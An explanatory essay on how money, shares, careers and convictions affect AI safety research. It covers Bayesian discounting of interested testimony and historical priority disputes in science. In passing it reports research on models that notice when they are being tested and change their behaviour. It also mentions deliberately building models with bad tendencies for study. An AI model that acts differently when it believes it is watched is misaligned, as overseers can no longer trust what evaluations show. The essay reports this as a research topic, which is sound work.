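# Motives of researchers and funders in AI safety, and what they mean for the quality of the science

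## What do people in AI safety stand to gain from their work?

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harms from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Some of it resembles product testing, in which researchers try to trick a chatbot into helping with a crime, then build defences against the tricks that worked. Other work prepares for more powerful systems. In its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists tasks such as keeping AI systems honest as they surpass human ability and deliberately building models with bad tendencies to study how those tendencies arise.

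Researchers do this work in four kinds of place. AI companies study their own models, which they can access more fully than anyone else. Non-profit organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, test models from outside. University groups work on everything from mathematical theory to experiments on freely available models. Some governments have their own institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advert from 2026, describes a British government team studying models that notice when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

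Everyone in AI safety gains something from their work, as plumbers and cancer researchers do. These gains matter to everyone else because scientists repeat only some of each other's experiments and take many results on trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) notes of science in general. Officials and the public have to take even more on trust.

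### Motive, incentive, conflict of interest, bias and credit

Five words need fixed meanings, because an accusation that uses one of them often borrows its force from another.

- A motive is what a person wants from doing the work, such as truth, money, a career, esteem or a better world.
- An incentive is a reward or penalty that a person's surroundings attach to an action, whether or not it moves that person.
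- A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could sway judgement about a primary duty, such as accuracy.
- Bias is a systematic tilt of results or conclusions away from what the evidence supports.
- Credit is recognition by other researchers, which turns into jobs, grants and prizes.

Suppose a researcher owns shares in the AI company she works for, and she discovers that its newest model will, under certain conditions, help a user break into a bank's computers. She publishes her finding, which is correct.

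The shares gave her an incentive to keep quiet, since bad news about the model could lower their price. They also gave her a conflict of interest from the day she received them, and she still has it after publishing. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, so a conflict can exist even if no undue influence occurs.

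The model has the flaw whatever the researcher's motive was, and nobody else can see that motive. She may have wanted to protect the bank's customers or disliked the team that trained the model. The shares gave her a reason not to report the flaw, but she also stood to gain credit for reporting it, because other researchers admire people who find serious flaws. Her report is unbiased, but one accurate report can't show that her work as a whole is. To judge that, one would need to know what else she found and whether she wrote up comforting results more readily than alarming ones.

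### Salary and shares

Pay is the easiest gain to measure. Anthropic's advert lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus shares. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an advert from March 2026, lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, so a non-profit can come fairly close to a company on salary alone. The British government pays much less, with most offers at the AI Security Institute between £65,000 and £145,000.

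The largest sums come from shares, though, which a non-profit can't give its staff. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. Holdings varied widely. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cited an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, had at least $100 million. Both figures are for staff in general, and safety researchers' holdings may be larger or smaller.

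A one per cent fall in the share price costs someone with $44 million in shares $440,000, about a year's salary in the advert. A single safety paper is unlikely to move the price of a company that size by one per cent. Advice to delay or withdraw a major model might, if managers followed it, so the money probably influences that kind of judgement more than most published research. Staff also can't quickly remove this incentive by selling their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

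Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the listing price. The company also offers to match donations of shares by its staff. But a researcher who plans to give everything away still has reason to want a high share price, because it makes the gift larger.

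### Jobs, promotion and esteem

For a researcher without shares, the main material gain from a good result is often the next job. The AI Security Institute asked applicants for a record of good work, such as technical publications or blog posts. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from the institute to companies, so someone who tests a company's model this year may apply to work there next year. Inside a company, promotion depends on managers who also have products to release.

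Esteem is pleasant in itself, and it also helps a researcher's career. According to the philosopher David Hull, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists earn credit to the extent that colleagues see them as contributing to the search for true theories, and their reputation then gives them access to grants, collaborations and prizes. Esteem is therefore hard to classify as a financial or non-financial gain, because the esteem a researcher earns from a paper may lead to a salary a year later.

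### Influence on policy, and attachment to a cause

Some people would accept lower pay for influence over how the world handles AI. The AI Security Institute offers recruits "direct influence" on how governments and companies govern and deploy the most advanced systems, and freedom from product pressure. A researcher who takes a job there instead of at a company is presumably giving up money for influence or independence.

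Attachment to a cause has been part of the field since its beginnings. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and whose followers came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected dangers. For people with such commitments, a result can threaten their cause as well as their income. A researcher who has warned for ten years that AI systems will escape human control has reason to be slow to accept evidence that they won't. The same is true of a professor who has spent ten years calling the danger science fiction and is then shown evidence for it.

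People committed to a cause can also turn against their employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, and he joined protesters outside its headquarters on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Nolan also quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

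Everyone in this exchange has a stake, but that doesn't settle who is right about Anthropic. Anthropic has shareholders, Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and Coxon has a reason to stand by a very public resignation.

### Do non-financial interests count as conflicts of interest?

Owning shares creates a conflict of interest by anyone's definition. Whether influence and conviction do too is disputed, and most of the arguments come from medicine. The 2020 article *Beyond Money* points out that the rules of the US National Institutes of Health cover only financial conflicts, while those of England's National Health Service also cover personal benefits such as professional reputation.

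Bero and Grundy would keep the term narrow. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

- A person could in principle get rid of a conflict. An investigator can sell shares but cannot shed her training or her beliefs.
- A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Industry money tilts studies towards the sponsor, whereas a scientist in search of glory can find it on either side of a question.
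- A conflict can reach far beyond one person. A sponsor can amplify one point of view across a whole field, while an individual's convictions mostly affect that individual's own work.

They do recognize one non-financial conflict of interest, personal relationships. A scientist reviewing her own student's grant application will predictably favor the student, and the funder can assign the review to someone else.

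Bero and Grundy's worry is partly practical, because if strong views count as conflicts of interest, companies can easily remove their best-informed critics. In a 2005 Scottish case, a judge considered Imperial Tobacco's paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had dedicated their careers to their research. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of scientists whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees because of "intellectual" conflicts, in which every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry.

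Most people who write about non-financial interests in research treat them as conflicts of interest. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 articles and found 198 that did so and 7 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly half of the articles were editorials, letters and similar opinion pieces, only six discussed actual instances, and people who think non-financial conflicts don't exist have little reason to write about them.

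The reasons those articles give deserve more weight than the count. A researcher with a strong belief may choose the analysis most likely to give the result she wants, or play down the limits of her study. Bauer and colleagues describe three articles on abortion that Sage journals retracted. The lead author and several co-authors had ties to anti-abortion organisations but had declared no conflict of interest. Reviewers who re-examined the papers found errors and misleading presentation of data. The ties were a reason to check the papers more closely, though the errors would have been errors whoever had made them.

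The two sides disagree most clearly about interests that a person cannot give up. Bero and Grundy hold that if an interest is permanent, it is part of who the researcher is and so not a conflict. One proposal in the review would instead have researchers declare an interest, such as a religious view, when it is relevant, could substantially change the outcome and is unlikely to change. Bero and Grundy's test seems sensible for an institution deciding what to forbid. It is less useful to a reader deciding how far to trust a result, because a belief that someone cannot give up may distort their judgement as much as shares they could sell.

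The desire for fame doesn't consistently favor one conclusion in AI safety, because a researcher can become famous by exposing a dangerous model or by showing that a celebrated scare was a mistake. A declared position, however, pushes a researcher in a direction that anyone who knows the position can predict. Convictions can also become widely shared when employers and funders select for them. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The question may keep out people who only want money, but if it works, Anthropic will also end up with more people who already believe in its mission.

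Excluding everyone with a commitment would be a poor remedy, because the people with the fewest commitments probably also know the least about the subject. Bero and Grundy themselves want researchers to be open about their interests and review panels to include opposing views, so the two camps disagree less about what to do than about the term. Here, "conflict of interest" on its own means a financial conflict, and influence and attachment to a cause are named separately.

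### Who pays, and what they may want

Whoever pays for the research has interests too, and they differ by the kind of payer:

- Company managers may want models that customers trust and regulators leave alone.
- Philanthropic funders, the foundations and donors who pay by grants and not for a commercial return, may want progress on a danger they already believe in.
- Government officials may want early warning of threats, and evidence for policies they will have to defend.
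- University leaders may want publications, outside grants and prestige.

One project can have several funders. The UK AI Security Institute created The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and industrial backers. It supports research outside the big companies on making AI systems behave as people intend. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant from OpenAI to the fund, about a fifth of the total. One reason OpenAI gave was that such research would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as models grow. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence which projects the fund selects, though applicants still know that some of the money comes from the company.

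Much more company wealth may soon go to philanthropy. Besides the founders' pledge, Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and Pollard found charities preparing for gifts from its newly rich employees. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that many of those employees have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety as a cause. If part of the money goes to groups that examine AI companies, some of Anthropic's outside examiners will depend on donations that rise and fall with its share price.

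Whether these gains make a finding in AI safety research less believable probably depends on how easily outsiders can check it. When a researcher reports that a public chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question, her shares and convictions hardly matter, because anyone can type in the question. When a company reports that its own unreleased model is safe enough to sell, outsiders have to take far more on trust.

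## When is a motive evidence against a claim?

People often dismiss a claim about AI by pointing to what the speaker gains from it. If a researcher warns that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, someone will reply that her non-profit raises more money when donors are frightened. If an executive calls the same model safe, someone will reply that he has a product to sell. The full argument against either speaker has four premises and a conclusion:

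1. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
2. The prospect of that gain affects what the speaker says.
3. The effect is so strong that the speaker would probably make the claim even if it were false.
4. Listeners have nothing to go on except the speaker's word.
5. So the claim is not credible.

Any of the premises can be false. A person may have conflicting incentives, like a shareholder who would win credit by exposing a flaw in her own company's model. An incentive may not influence the person who has it, or it may lead her to describe a danger in stronger terms but not to invent one. Listeners also often have other evidence, such as published code or a rival's experiment.

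The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Not credible" can mean either that the speaker's word gives us little reason to believe the claim or that the claim is probably false. Only the first follows from the premises.

### Fallacies about motive

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from while ignoring the evidence for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't determine whether the position is right, and neither would her courage if she had taken it at a cost to her campaign funds.

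A circumstantial ad hominem attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving even though the studies may be sound.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian essayist, mocked a related habit in the 1940s and named it "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he became so silly. Lewis credited the method to an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Lewis's serious example was a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out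 whether this is wishful thinking is to check the arithmetic, and the man's psychology is relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong.

Klement explains why a bad origin doesn't show that a belief is false. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but an unreliable source can still be right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. We could infer that a belief is false from its source only if the source were "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right, and such sources are rare. A fundraiser who exaggerates dangers is probably not anti-reliable. She may sound the alarm too often, but presumably not more often when there is no danger than when there is.

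### Relying on someone's word

Anyone can check Lewis's examples, a theorem about triangles and a column of figures. Suppose instead that only the man can see his accounts. Then everyone else has to rely on his honesty and his arithmetic, and his wish to be rich becomes relevant.

A lot of science is in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher John Hardwig's example of large physics experiments, in which each specialist has to trust the other specialists' results and no single participant fully understands the evidence for the final measurement. An outsider reading about an AI company's unreleased model is in a worse position than any of those physicists.

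Motives are also relevant when an argument starts from the fact that people believe something. Some people argue that AI must be dangerous because so many of the researchers who build it are worried. This assumes that evidence best explains the worry, so by Klement's analysis it is fair to offer another explanation, such as money, esteem or fashion. This reply weakens the argument from what researchers believe, but doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. The same reply applies equally to the argument that AI must be safe because most engineers aren't worried.

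Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further and denies that real accusations of bias are fallacies. He thinks people make them as warnings to look closely. One of his examples is a Canadian climate scientist who told a public meeting in 2005 that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. The scientist later agreed with Hitchcock that he had meant to encourage careful scrutiny. This is weak support, because the scientist had also told the meeting that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth, and he accepted the milder reading only after Hitchcock suggested it. People surely do sometimes conclude that a claim is wrong because someone was paid to make it. Still, the milder reading is good advice, because a motive is a reason to examine a claim more closely but can't replace that examination.

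### How far a motive should move us

Probability theory can put a size on the discount. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to reports from sources of differing reliability. For a report of danger, the rule is:

odds of danger after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the danger is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

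The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the report is if the danger exists than if it doesn't.

Suppose that a new AI model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and that an expert with nothing at stake has already examined 100 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones. She reported danger for 90 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones. Of her 100 reports of danger, 90 were correct, so if she reports that the new model is dangerous, belief in the danger should rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

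Suppose an expert who gains by reporting danger reports it for 95 of the dangerous models and 60 of the harmless ones. Only 95 of his 155 reports are correct, so a report from him raises belief that a model is dangerous to about 61 per cent. An expert who loses by reporting danger might report it for 50 of the dangerous models and 2 of the harmless ones. She misses half the dangerous models, but 50 of her 52 reports are correct, so a report from her raises that belief to about 96 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative.

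| Expert | Reports danger, per 100 dangerous models | Reports danger, per 100 harmless models | Belief in danger after a report | Belief in danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Gains by reporting danger | 95 | 60 | 61% | 11% |
| Loses by reporting danger | 50 | 2 | 96% | 34% |

A listener can discount an expert's report without accusing the expert of dishonesty, even when the expert stands to gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by the philosopher Torsten Wilholt that researchers have to trade false alarms against missed discoveries, and do so according to which mistake they think is worse. Someone who thinks a missed danger would be a catastrophe may honestly report danger on slight evidence. Someone whose income depends on there being a danger may do the same without noticing why.

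If an expert would report danger for 80 of the dangerous models and also for 80 of the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is one and the report should not change anyone's mind. A listener who thought the danger 50 per cent likely should still think so, and one who began at 10 per cent should stay at 10 per cent. Showing that a speaker would have said the same thing either way returns us to what we believed before she spoke, but it doesn't show that she is wrong. The report from the expert with the 60 false alarms is still weak evidence that the danger is real.

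Hahn and colleagues show that doubt about a source also limits how far its reports can raise belief, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a speaker has conclusive evidence and reports it honestly, and a 40 per cent chance that she would announce a danger whatever she found. If a listener starts at even odds that the danger is real, her announcement can't raise his belief above 71 per cent. Adding vivid detail doesn't help, because she could add it even if she were making the story up.

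People seem to reason roughly like this without being taught to. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 school students in Wales short dialogues in which one person argued, for instance, that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a junk email. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the extra experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*. The study only compared a scientific journal with junk email, so it doesn't show how well people judge financial motives.

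### Testimony against interest

Courts have long given special treatment to statements that harm the person who makes them. The US Federal Rules of Evidence (as amended to December 2024) generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. They make an exception when the speaker can't testify and her statement was so contrary to her financial interest, or so likely to expose her to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. If the statement exposes her to criminal liability and a party offers it in a criminal case, other circumstances must also clearly support its trustworthiness.

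The rule is only about sincerity, because a person who speaks against her own interest probably believes what she says but can still be mistaken. The 96 per cent in the example assumes that the expert raises only 2 false alarms per 100 harmless models. If honest mistakes raised that number to 10, her report would raise belief to only 83 per cent, less than a report from the expert with nothing at stake would.

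It can also be hard to tell what someone's interest is. An employee who resigns from an AI company and denounces it gives up a salary but may gain the admiration of people who already distrusted it. People also disagree about whether AI companies gain or lose by warning about AI.

### When checking can replace trust

Suppose the expert who gains by reporting danger has reported that a model is dangerous, and we now put the probability that he is right at 61 per cent. Someone else then runs a test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the test flags this model, the probability rises to about 93 per cent. The test alone would have raised it from 50 to 90 per cent, so the expert's report now adds only about three points. If the test doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to about 15 per cent. In both cases the probability depends mostly on the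 test result, and the expert's motive hardly matters any more.

This holds only if the test is independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to the expert's. If he designed the test, the same error could produce both his report and the test's result.

How much a motive matters therefore depends on how far outsiders can test a claim without trusting the person who makes it. Motives matter least for a mathematical proof or a program that anyone can run. Klement imagines a mathematician who has just proved something surprising and reassures herself that she rarely makes mistakes. That reassurance depends on facts about her, and should be weaker if she was tired or under pressure to publish. The proof doesn't depend on those facts, so a reader who works through every step can judge it without considering her motives.

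Motives still matter somewhat when a claim rests on a proof or public code. A proof about an AI system starts from assumptions about that system, and an author may prefer assumptions that make the system look safe, although readers can see them. Somebody also has to check the work, which can take a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it took 12 years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

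But a claim that others could easily check deserves more confidence even before anyone checks it, because the author risks embarrassment if it is wrong. If that risk cut the interested expert's false alarms from 60 to 20, his report would raise our confidence to 83 per cent instead of 61.

An experiment on a company's private model is much harder to check, because outsiders can read the write-up but can't repeat the experiment. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers who take money from AI companies, lists choices that a published study may not reveal, such as whether the researchers dropped inconvenient results or thought of their hypothesis after seeing the data. In such cases, the motives of the people who ran the experiment deserve real weight.

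The Federal Rules of Evidence suggest a partial remedy. A party may summarise documents too bulky to examine in court, but must let the other parties examine the originals. An AI company could similarly let outside researchers read the full records of an experiment or run it again. The more of its work they could check, the less the company's motives would matter.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument that a layperson can't check from those that a layperson can check now or later. A layperson can check a forecast of what AI will be able to do next year by waiting until then. But nobody can check a forecast that humans will lose control of AI in twenty years until the answer comes too late to be useful.

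Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. For a long-range forecast, a track record on shorter forecasts helps, although skill at predicting next year's models may not extend to predicting an unprecedented event.

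Agreement among experts is easy to overrate when they share an incentive. Suppose ten experts each gain by reporting danger and, as before, report it 95 per cent of the time when it is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not. If their mistakes were independent, ten reports of danger would raise belief from 50 to 99 per cent. If a shared incentive made all ten give the same report, they would count as one expert, and belief would rise only to 61 per cent. Real groups of forecasters fall somewhere in between, though it is hard to say where. Motives therefore matter most for long-range forecasts, including forecasts that nothing will go wrong.

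### People who deny a danger

An expert who loses by reporting danger, as someone with shares in an AI company might, also gains by denying it. If she reports no danger, belief in the danger falls only from 50 to 34 per cent. The same report from an expert with nothing at stake would lower it to 10 per cent.

Suppose a fundraiser with the motives of the second expert in the table reports that a model is dangerous, and the shareholder then reports that it is safe. A reader who takes both motives into account ends up with about a 45 per cent belief that the model is dangerous, close to where they began. A reader who discounts the fundraiser's report but treats the shareholder as if she had nothing at stake ends up at 15 per cent, even though nothing about the model has changed.

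Both sides in disputes about AI usually stand to gain. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* responds to an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, that asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. The essay supports disclosure but argues that critics of AI have interests too: journals more readily publish articles that criticise AI, grants go to people who find ethical problems with it, and chatbots have made professors' jobs harder. It also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. The essay's author has defended AI in several articles and reports taking no money from the industry.

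In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what listeners should do when every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from theirs, which he suspects is the usual situation. He points out that listeners can lack good reason to trust someone without having good reason to distrust them. When every expert has a stake, listeners can still discount each one's claims by a fair amount and rely more on whatever they can test.

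### Motives and the evidence that nobody collects

A serious objection to relying on checks is that motives affect which studies people carry out, and checking the finished studies one by one can't reveal what is missing. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes how an industry can fund research that is accurate and still misleading, for example by paying for honest work on other possible causes of a harm. An AI company could pay philosophers to write about nuclear war. Every article might be sound, and readers would still hear less about AI. Selective publishing, in which researchers or sponsors release only the results they like, can mislead in a similar way.

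The objection is right about single claims, and the Bayesian approach helps to show what else to ask. Hahn and colleagues discuss arguments such as "genetically modified food is safe, because no study has found harm". The argument gets stronger with every study that could have found harm and didn't. If nobody has looked, the lack of reports isn't evidence of safety, because there would be none even if the food were harmful. Similarly, when a company has found no sign that its model deceives people, one needs to know how hard anyone looked, and whether any of those looking would have been pleased to find something.

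Research can be lopsided without being biased. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* complains that philosophers write mostly against AI, but grants that whether they do so too much depends on how harmful AI is. We should expect mostly alarming papers if funders reward alarm, but also if AI is dangerous, so we can't distinguish these explanations by counting papers. It would help more to know whether researchers who hoped to find AI safe had the money and access to look, and what they found.

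## Has good science been done for fame and money?

Scientists wanted credit and money long before anyone did AI research, and historians know a good deal about the motives of people whose results have held up for centuries. People who wanted fame or money produced much of physics and biology, so those motives don't make a finding worthless.

### Why scientists fight over who came first

In a 1957 address, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, the American sociologist Robert Merton described quarrels throughout the history of science over who discovered something first. Galileo attacked several rivals who claimed his instruments or astronomical discoveries as their own. Isaac Newton fought Robert Hooke over optics and gravity, and Gottfried Leibniz over calculus. Hooke also fought Christiaan Huygens over the spring that regulates a watch. The Bernoullis, a family of Swiss mathematicians, fought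 each other. There were also disputes over whether Henry Cavendish, James Watt or Antoine Lavoisier first showed that water is a compound, and whether John Couch Adams or Urbain Le Verrier first predicted the planet Neptune.

Merton thought vanity explained very little about why great scientists fought over credit, because there are egotists in every occupation and many of these scientists were modest about everything else. Cavendish was so shy that he gave orders to his female servants by leaving notes. Many of the people who argued most fiercely were bystanders who had no credit to gain. The argument over who discovered the composition of water was loudest in the 1830s and 1840s, when Cavendish, Watt and Lavoisier were all dead. Merton also noticed that people on every side sounded morally indignant, as if someone had broken a rule.

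Merton traced the fights over priority to the norms of science itself. Scientists are expected to be original and then to give their results away by publishing them. A mathematician can't charge people for using her theorem, so all she keeps is the recognition that it was hers. The priority rule is the custom of giving most of the credit for a discovery to whoever reports it first, so a rival who publishes before her can take even that recognition. On Merton's account, a scientist who fights for priority is defending the only property her profession allows her. Scientists are also expected to be humble, which is why so many are embarrassed to care about credit.

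Merton relied on anecdotes, and scientists who fought over credit left more records than those who didn't care about it. He didn't rule out vanity either, since a profession that rewards people with recognition will probably attract people who crave it. But if he was even roughly right, nearly all scientists want credit, good and bad alike, so we learn little about how a particular researcher's work compares with her colleagues' by finding out that she wants it.

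Merton (1942) argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* that science is distinguished by how its institutions control a wide range of motives, above all by exposing each scientist's work to other experts. He thought it was a mistake to look for a special motive in scientists, and he saw no good evidence that they were more honest than other people.

### Newton, Darwin and the double helix

In 1686 Newton was finishing the *Principia*, his book on motion and gravity, when Hooke demanded credit for the idea that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Hooke had suggested this to him in letters about six years earlier. Newton was so angry that he cut back his references to Hooke and threatened to withhold the third part of the book, which applied the theory to planets, tides and comets. The astronomer Edmond Halley, who was paying for the printing, persuaded him to keep the third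 part.

Hooke had a good idea, but Newton worked out the mathematics that connected it to the orbits of the planets. Newton's temper didn't affect the accuracy of his theory, which Halley later used to predict that a comet he had seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758. It did, after all three men had died.

Newton behaved worse towards Leibniz. Newton had worked out calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it for decades. Leibniz found it independently in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. When Leibniz later complained to the Royal Society that one of its members had accused him of plagiarism, the Society appointed a committee. Newton, the Society's president, secretly wrote much of the committee's report, which found in his favour, and then reviewed it anonymously in the Society's journal.

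Historians now credit both Newton and Leibniz with inventing the calculus. Any competent mathematician could test either version on a problem with a known answer, and both versions passed. Newton cheated on the question of who had thought of what in 1666, which mathematicians could not test in this way because the answer lay in private papers and letters.

Isaac Newton's dislike of disputes kept some of his good work from other scientists. He published his *Opticks* in 1704, the year after his critic Robert Hooke died, and explained in the preface that he had delayed printing it to avoid arguments.

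Charles Darwin wanted priority too, but it embarrassed him. "I rather hate the idea of writing for priority," he told the geologist Charles Lyell in May 1856, but admitted it would vex him if anyone published his doctrines first. He had been working on natural selection since the late 1830s. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, sent him an essay that set out the same theory.

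Darwin wrote to Lyell, "So all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed." He added that his unfinished book would lose none of its value, because all the labour lay in applying the theory. A week later, on 25 June 1858, he pointed out to Lyell that everything in Wallace's essay was already in a fuller sketch of his own, copied in 1844, which the botanist Joseph Hooker had read. In his next letter, written while his baby son was dying, Darwin asked whether it would be fair to take advantage of knowing that Wallace was in the field. He found it hard to lose a priority of many years but didn't think this changed what was just.

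Lyell and Hooker presented Darwin's and Wallace's work to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858, without asking Wallace. Darwin had been privately convinced of his theory for twenty years, but fear of losing priority seems to have made him hurry to finish *On the Origin of Species*, which came out in November 1859. The blogger Dynomight (2023), in *Winner take all science*, thinks it would have been better if Darwin hadn't waited so long.

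The book persuaded most naturalists fairly quickly that species descend from common ancestors. But most biologists accepted natural selection as the main cause of adaptation only in the 1930s and 1940s, after genetics had supplied the account of heredity that Darwin lacked. His theory was much harder to check than Newton's work on the comet, and he had partly made up for this by collecting evidence for so long.

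James Watson wrote without embarrassment about his ambition in *The Double Helix*, his 1968 memoir of how he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, listed what shocked readers: a race to beat a rival to the discovery, a determination to get data from reluctant or unwitting collaborators, and an open desire to win the Nobel Prize.

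Watson and Crick's rival was Linus Pauling in California. Rosalind Franklin, at King's College London, contributed to their work without knowing it. Her colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson an X-ray image of DNA that her group had taken, now known as Photo 51. Watson and Crick also saw some of her measurements in a report she had not written for them.

Watson and Crick treated Rosalind Franklin badly, and their structure for DNA was right. It also explained how a cell could copy its genes, since each strand determines the other. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed that the strands separate and that each new molecule keeps one old strand. Two earlier models were wrong. Watson and Crick built a three-stranded model in 1951, and Rosalind Franklin saw at once that it couldn't be right. Pauling published another three-stranded model early in 1953, with an error in basic chemistry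 that Watson and Crick spotted immediately. All the main competitors wanted to be first, so their ambition can't explain why one model was right and two were wrong.

### Galileo, beer, telephones and genomes

Galileo needed money when he discovered four moons of Jupiter in January 1610. He was a professor in Padua with family debts, and he wanted a post at the court of Cosimo de' Medici, the Grand Duke of Tuscany. Before publishing, he asked the Grand Duke's secretary whether to name the moons after Cosimo or his whole family. The secretary chose the family, and Galileo announced the "Medicean Stars" that March in a book dedicated to Cosimo. By the summer he was the Grand Duke's mathematician and philosopher, with a large salary and no teaching duties.

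Galileo named the moons to flatter the Grand Duke, but anyone with a good enough telescope could check that they existed. Few people had one at first. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals who might be useful to him, while the astronomer Johannes Kepler had to borrow one from the Elector of Cologne. Kepler saw the moons in late summer, and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome, who had been sceptical, saw them by the end of the year. Galileo's search for patronage therefore delayed the checking by some months. The Grand Duke, however, had good reason to want the moons to be real, because people across Europe would have laughed at him if they were not.

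That same summer, Galileo wrote to the same secretary that Saturn consisted of three bodies. He had seen the planet's rings through a telescope too weak to show them properly, and Huygens published the correct explanation in 1659. Galileo had the same patron and ambitions when he studied Jupiter, but he was right about Jupiter because his telescope was good enough to observe it.

William Gosset worked for a commercial brewery. Guinness hired him in Dublin in 1899, and he had to judge barley, hops and brewing methods from small numbers of measurements. The standard statistical methods of the time assumed large samples. If a brewer takes four measurements and wants a range that will contain the true average 95 per cent of the time, the large-sample method goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured average. The standard error is the spread of the measurements divided by the square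 root of their number. This range is too narrow because it doesn't allow for the error in estimating the spread from only four measurements. It misses the true average about one time in seven instead of one in twenty.

Gosset worked out how the following quantity varies from one small sample to the next:

t = (measured average − true average) ÷ (spread of the measurements ÷ √number of measurements)

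With only four measurements, the brewer has to go 3.18 standard errors either side of the average to get a 95 per cent confidence interval, which makes it about 60 per cent wider than the usual large-sample formula would. Guinness restricted what its staff could publish, to protect trade secrets, so Gosset published the result in 1908 under the name "Student". He had tested the result by writing the measurements of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffling them and dealing out 750 samples of four. His derivation had a gap, which the statistician Ronald Fisher later filled with a proof. Scientists in almost every field now use the t-test, which is based on Gosset's result.

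Guinness paid for the work to learn something, and it gained only if the method was correct, because a wrong one would have led it to buy bad barley. A company that pays for research to persuade someone else, as tobacco firms did, can gain from a wrong answer.

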